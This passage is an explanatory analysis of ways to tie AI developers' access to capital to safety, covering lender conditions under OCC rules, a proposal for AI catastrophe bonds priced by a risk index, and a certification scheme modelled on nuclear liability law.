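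A bank can reduce its legal risk by tying each safety condition to repayment. The OCC wants decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". For example, a loan officer could require an outside evaluation based on an estimate of what the state suits might cost OpenAI. A condition meant only to protect hospital patients would be harder to defend. The OCC doesn't supervise private credit funds, so they have more freedom to set such a condition, but they also compete hard to make AI loans.

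### Published proposals to make capital depend on safety

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) sets out the most detailed published proposal, which is for AI catastrophe bonds. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. For AI, investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go to cover the losses instead of back to the investors.

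An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would grade each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse grades would pay investors a higher return. The commentary assumes an average yearly loss of 2% of the money invested. Investors would receive that 2% plus four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, or 10% to 14% in total. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would pay for about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

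That is very little for a catastrophe, and the price differences would hardly affect a large developer. Even if safety explained the whole gap between 10% and 14%, the difference would be $4 million a year on $100 million of cover, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every half hour of the third quarter. The commentary forecasts that the market will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators require cover and more companies join.

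The index doesn't exist yet, and it would face the same measurement problems and disagreements as existing safety scores. Someone would also have to define what counts as a disaster. A court judgment would be accurate but slow, while an automatic technical trigger would be fast but might miss the harm that matters. AI Frontiers acknowledges that investors would probably lose money on the bonds just as AI shares were falling, which could make the bonds hard to sell. It argues that a failed sale would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But buyers might equally stay away because the product was new and they didn't trust the index.

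Kierans and colleagues propose a less direct link between safety and capital. They want developers to document how they handle risks and suggest that a federal body certify this work. They cite US nuclear law, which limits operators' liability, as a model for an incentive. A lender could adopt part of this idea now by asking for the records before making a loan.

Critics of nuclear comparisons object that AI lacks the physical constraints and central control of nuclear weapons. Kierans and colleagues accept this and limit their comparison to civilian power stations. Another problem is that a liability cap would reduce *D*, the cost of an accident to the developer, and leave more of the loss with the victims. Lenders would then have less reason to check the developer's safety practices, unless the law made certification a condition of the cap.
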